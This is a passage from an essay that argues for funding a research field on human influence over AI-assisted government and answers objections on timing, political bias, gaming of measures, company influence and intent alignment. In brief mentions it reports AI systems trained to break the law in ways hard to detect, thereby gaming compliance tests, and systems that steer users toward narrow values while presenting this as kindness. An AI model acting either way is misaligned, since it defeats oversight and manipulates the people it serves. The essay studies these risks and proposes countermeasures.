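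Counting publications would be a poor way to test either split. Nothmann and colleagues describe how the Heising-Simons Foundation built up research on early mathematics teaching. Leading journals on early childhood education published 50 papers on the subject in the five years before 2012, and 304 between 2018 and 2022. The mathematics scores of American nine- and ten-year-olds were mostly flat or falling in recent years. The papers alone do not show that children learned more, though the foundation could reasonably reply that no single funder can change national scores.

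### Objections to building the field

Fields have taken decades to form, while AI companies release better models every few months. The Heising-Simons Foundation made 194 grants worth about $107 million between 2011 and 2023, and its evaluators still described early mathematics as an emerging field. Nothmann and colleagues write that the campaign for marriage equality in the United States took more than four decades. If software takes over most of a ministry's judgement within three years, a discipline that matures in the 2040s will be able to study the change but not influence it.

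A field can produce useful things before it matures. Nothmann, Farnham and Slobig (2026), in *Field Building on Multiple Timescales*, recommend that funders work at the same time on urgent needs, infrastructure that takes three to seven years, and distant goals. They describe the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's work against smoking, which began in the early 1990s with policy analysis and state coalitions. Five years later teenage smoking had risen sharply, so the foundation widened its work and helped to start a national campaign. Youth smoking has since fallen by 94% from its 1996 level, though taxes and regulation also contributed. For AI, an assessment could take five months and a test of legal wording about a year. If the change comes quickly, these may be the only parts of the field that are ready in time, which is a good reason to fund them early. Ministries also usually change more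 slowly than AI models, because they have contracts to finish and laws to amend.

A deeper objection is that the goal is political, because people disagree about what a government should do and whose wishes should count. Experts who define "responsive to human interests" could present their own politics as measurement, and officials might then dismiss an elected minister's changes as a fall in the index. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with AI systems meant to help people flourish, which could push users towards a narrow set of values while presenting this as kindness. It proposes that users and communities choose a system's aims and that many legitimate bodies oversee it.

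Researchers can avoid part of this problem by measuring influence without deciding how much of it anyone should have. Opponents and supporters of a housing scheme may disagree about whether residents should be able to block it, but they can agree on how many objections an official read and whether any of them changed the plan. The choice of what to count is still political, since an index that covers residents' objections but not developers' lobbying omits some of the influence on the plan. Letting rival groups nominate indicators and publishing the results separately would help. International IDEA does something similar, and provides no single index of democracy.

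Early measures may also do harm. Managers could game a rate of human review, and even an accurate measure could promote the wrong goal. If an AI system makes fewer mistakes than tired officials, a rule meant to preserve human influence by rewarding officials who overrule the system would lead to more wrongly refused claims. Kolt and colleagues expect developers to game tests of legal compliance too, perhaps unintentionally, by training systems to break the law in ways that are hard to detect.

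They suggest adding tests that target whatever the standard measure misses. An auditor of public offices could test staff with faulty recommendations they have not seen before, and change the recommendations every year. Researchers should also publish error rates next to rates of human review, so that an office can't improve one by making the other worse without anyone noticing. Douglas thinks bureaucratic rules against gradual disempowerment will almost certainly fail in the long run but matter a lot in the short run. If he is right, laws that use these measures should have an expiry date, so that a legislature has to check whether they still work. These precautions reduce gaming but will not end it, and make the measures more expensive.

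Researchers who depend on a company's data may stop asking certain questions without their colleagues noticing. Companies can also influence a field through the staff who write its papers. *Positive Alignment* lists an affiliation with Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic for more than half of its authors. The paper argues against leaving control with one institution, so it does not simply promote their employers. But its technical proposals focus on building better AI systems, and company staff are probably less likely than a trade union to ask whether an office should use such a system at all.

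The field can limit this influence because much of the evidence it needs, such as final decisions and appeals, is in public offices' own files. A ministry can require usable logs in its supplier's contract, and researchers can survey offices without an AI company's approval. Grants mainly for work on company data make up 12% of the budget in the data-first split and 6% in the people-first split. Losing access to that data would end some good projects but not the field. Researchers who have built a career on company data would still be exposed, so their grants should let them move to another question if access stops.

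The last objection, if correct, would make the whole effort pointless. If intent alignment succeeds, governments and citizens will have AI systems that can do a year of social science in an afternoon. These systems could design better institutions than any group of fellows and notice a loss of influence that humans had missed. Money spent on training people now would be better spent on aligning the AI systems. Douglas lists this among the most prominent counterarguments to *Gradual Disempowerment*, and his own guess about the theory of society and its members is partly consistent with it.

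Future AI systems may well do theoretical work better and more cheaply, which is a strong reason not to spend much on theory today. It is a weaker reason to put off collecting records. However capable it is, an AI system in 2032 can't interview officials in 2027 or read files that nobody kept. An intent-aligned system would also need someone with legal access to a ministry's records to ask it the question, and that user may be a minister who prefers not to know the answer.

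Douglas hopes to use AI for neutral mediation and for combining information at very large scale, which could make a small field far more productive. A fellow with such tools might check every file in an office where an assessor today could check only a sample. That would favour funding access, definitions and a modest number of well-placed people first, and leaving the large-scale data analysis until it becomes cheap.
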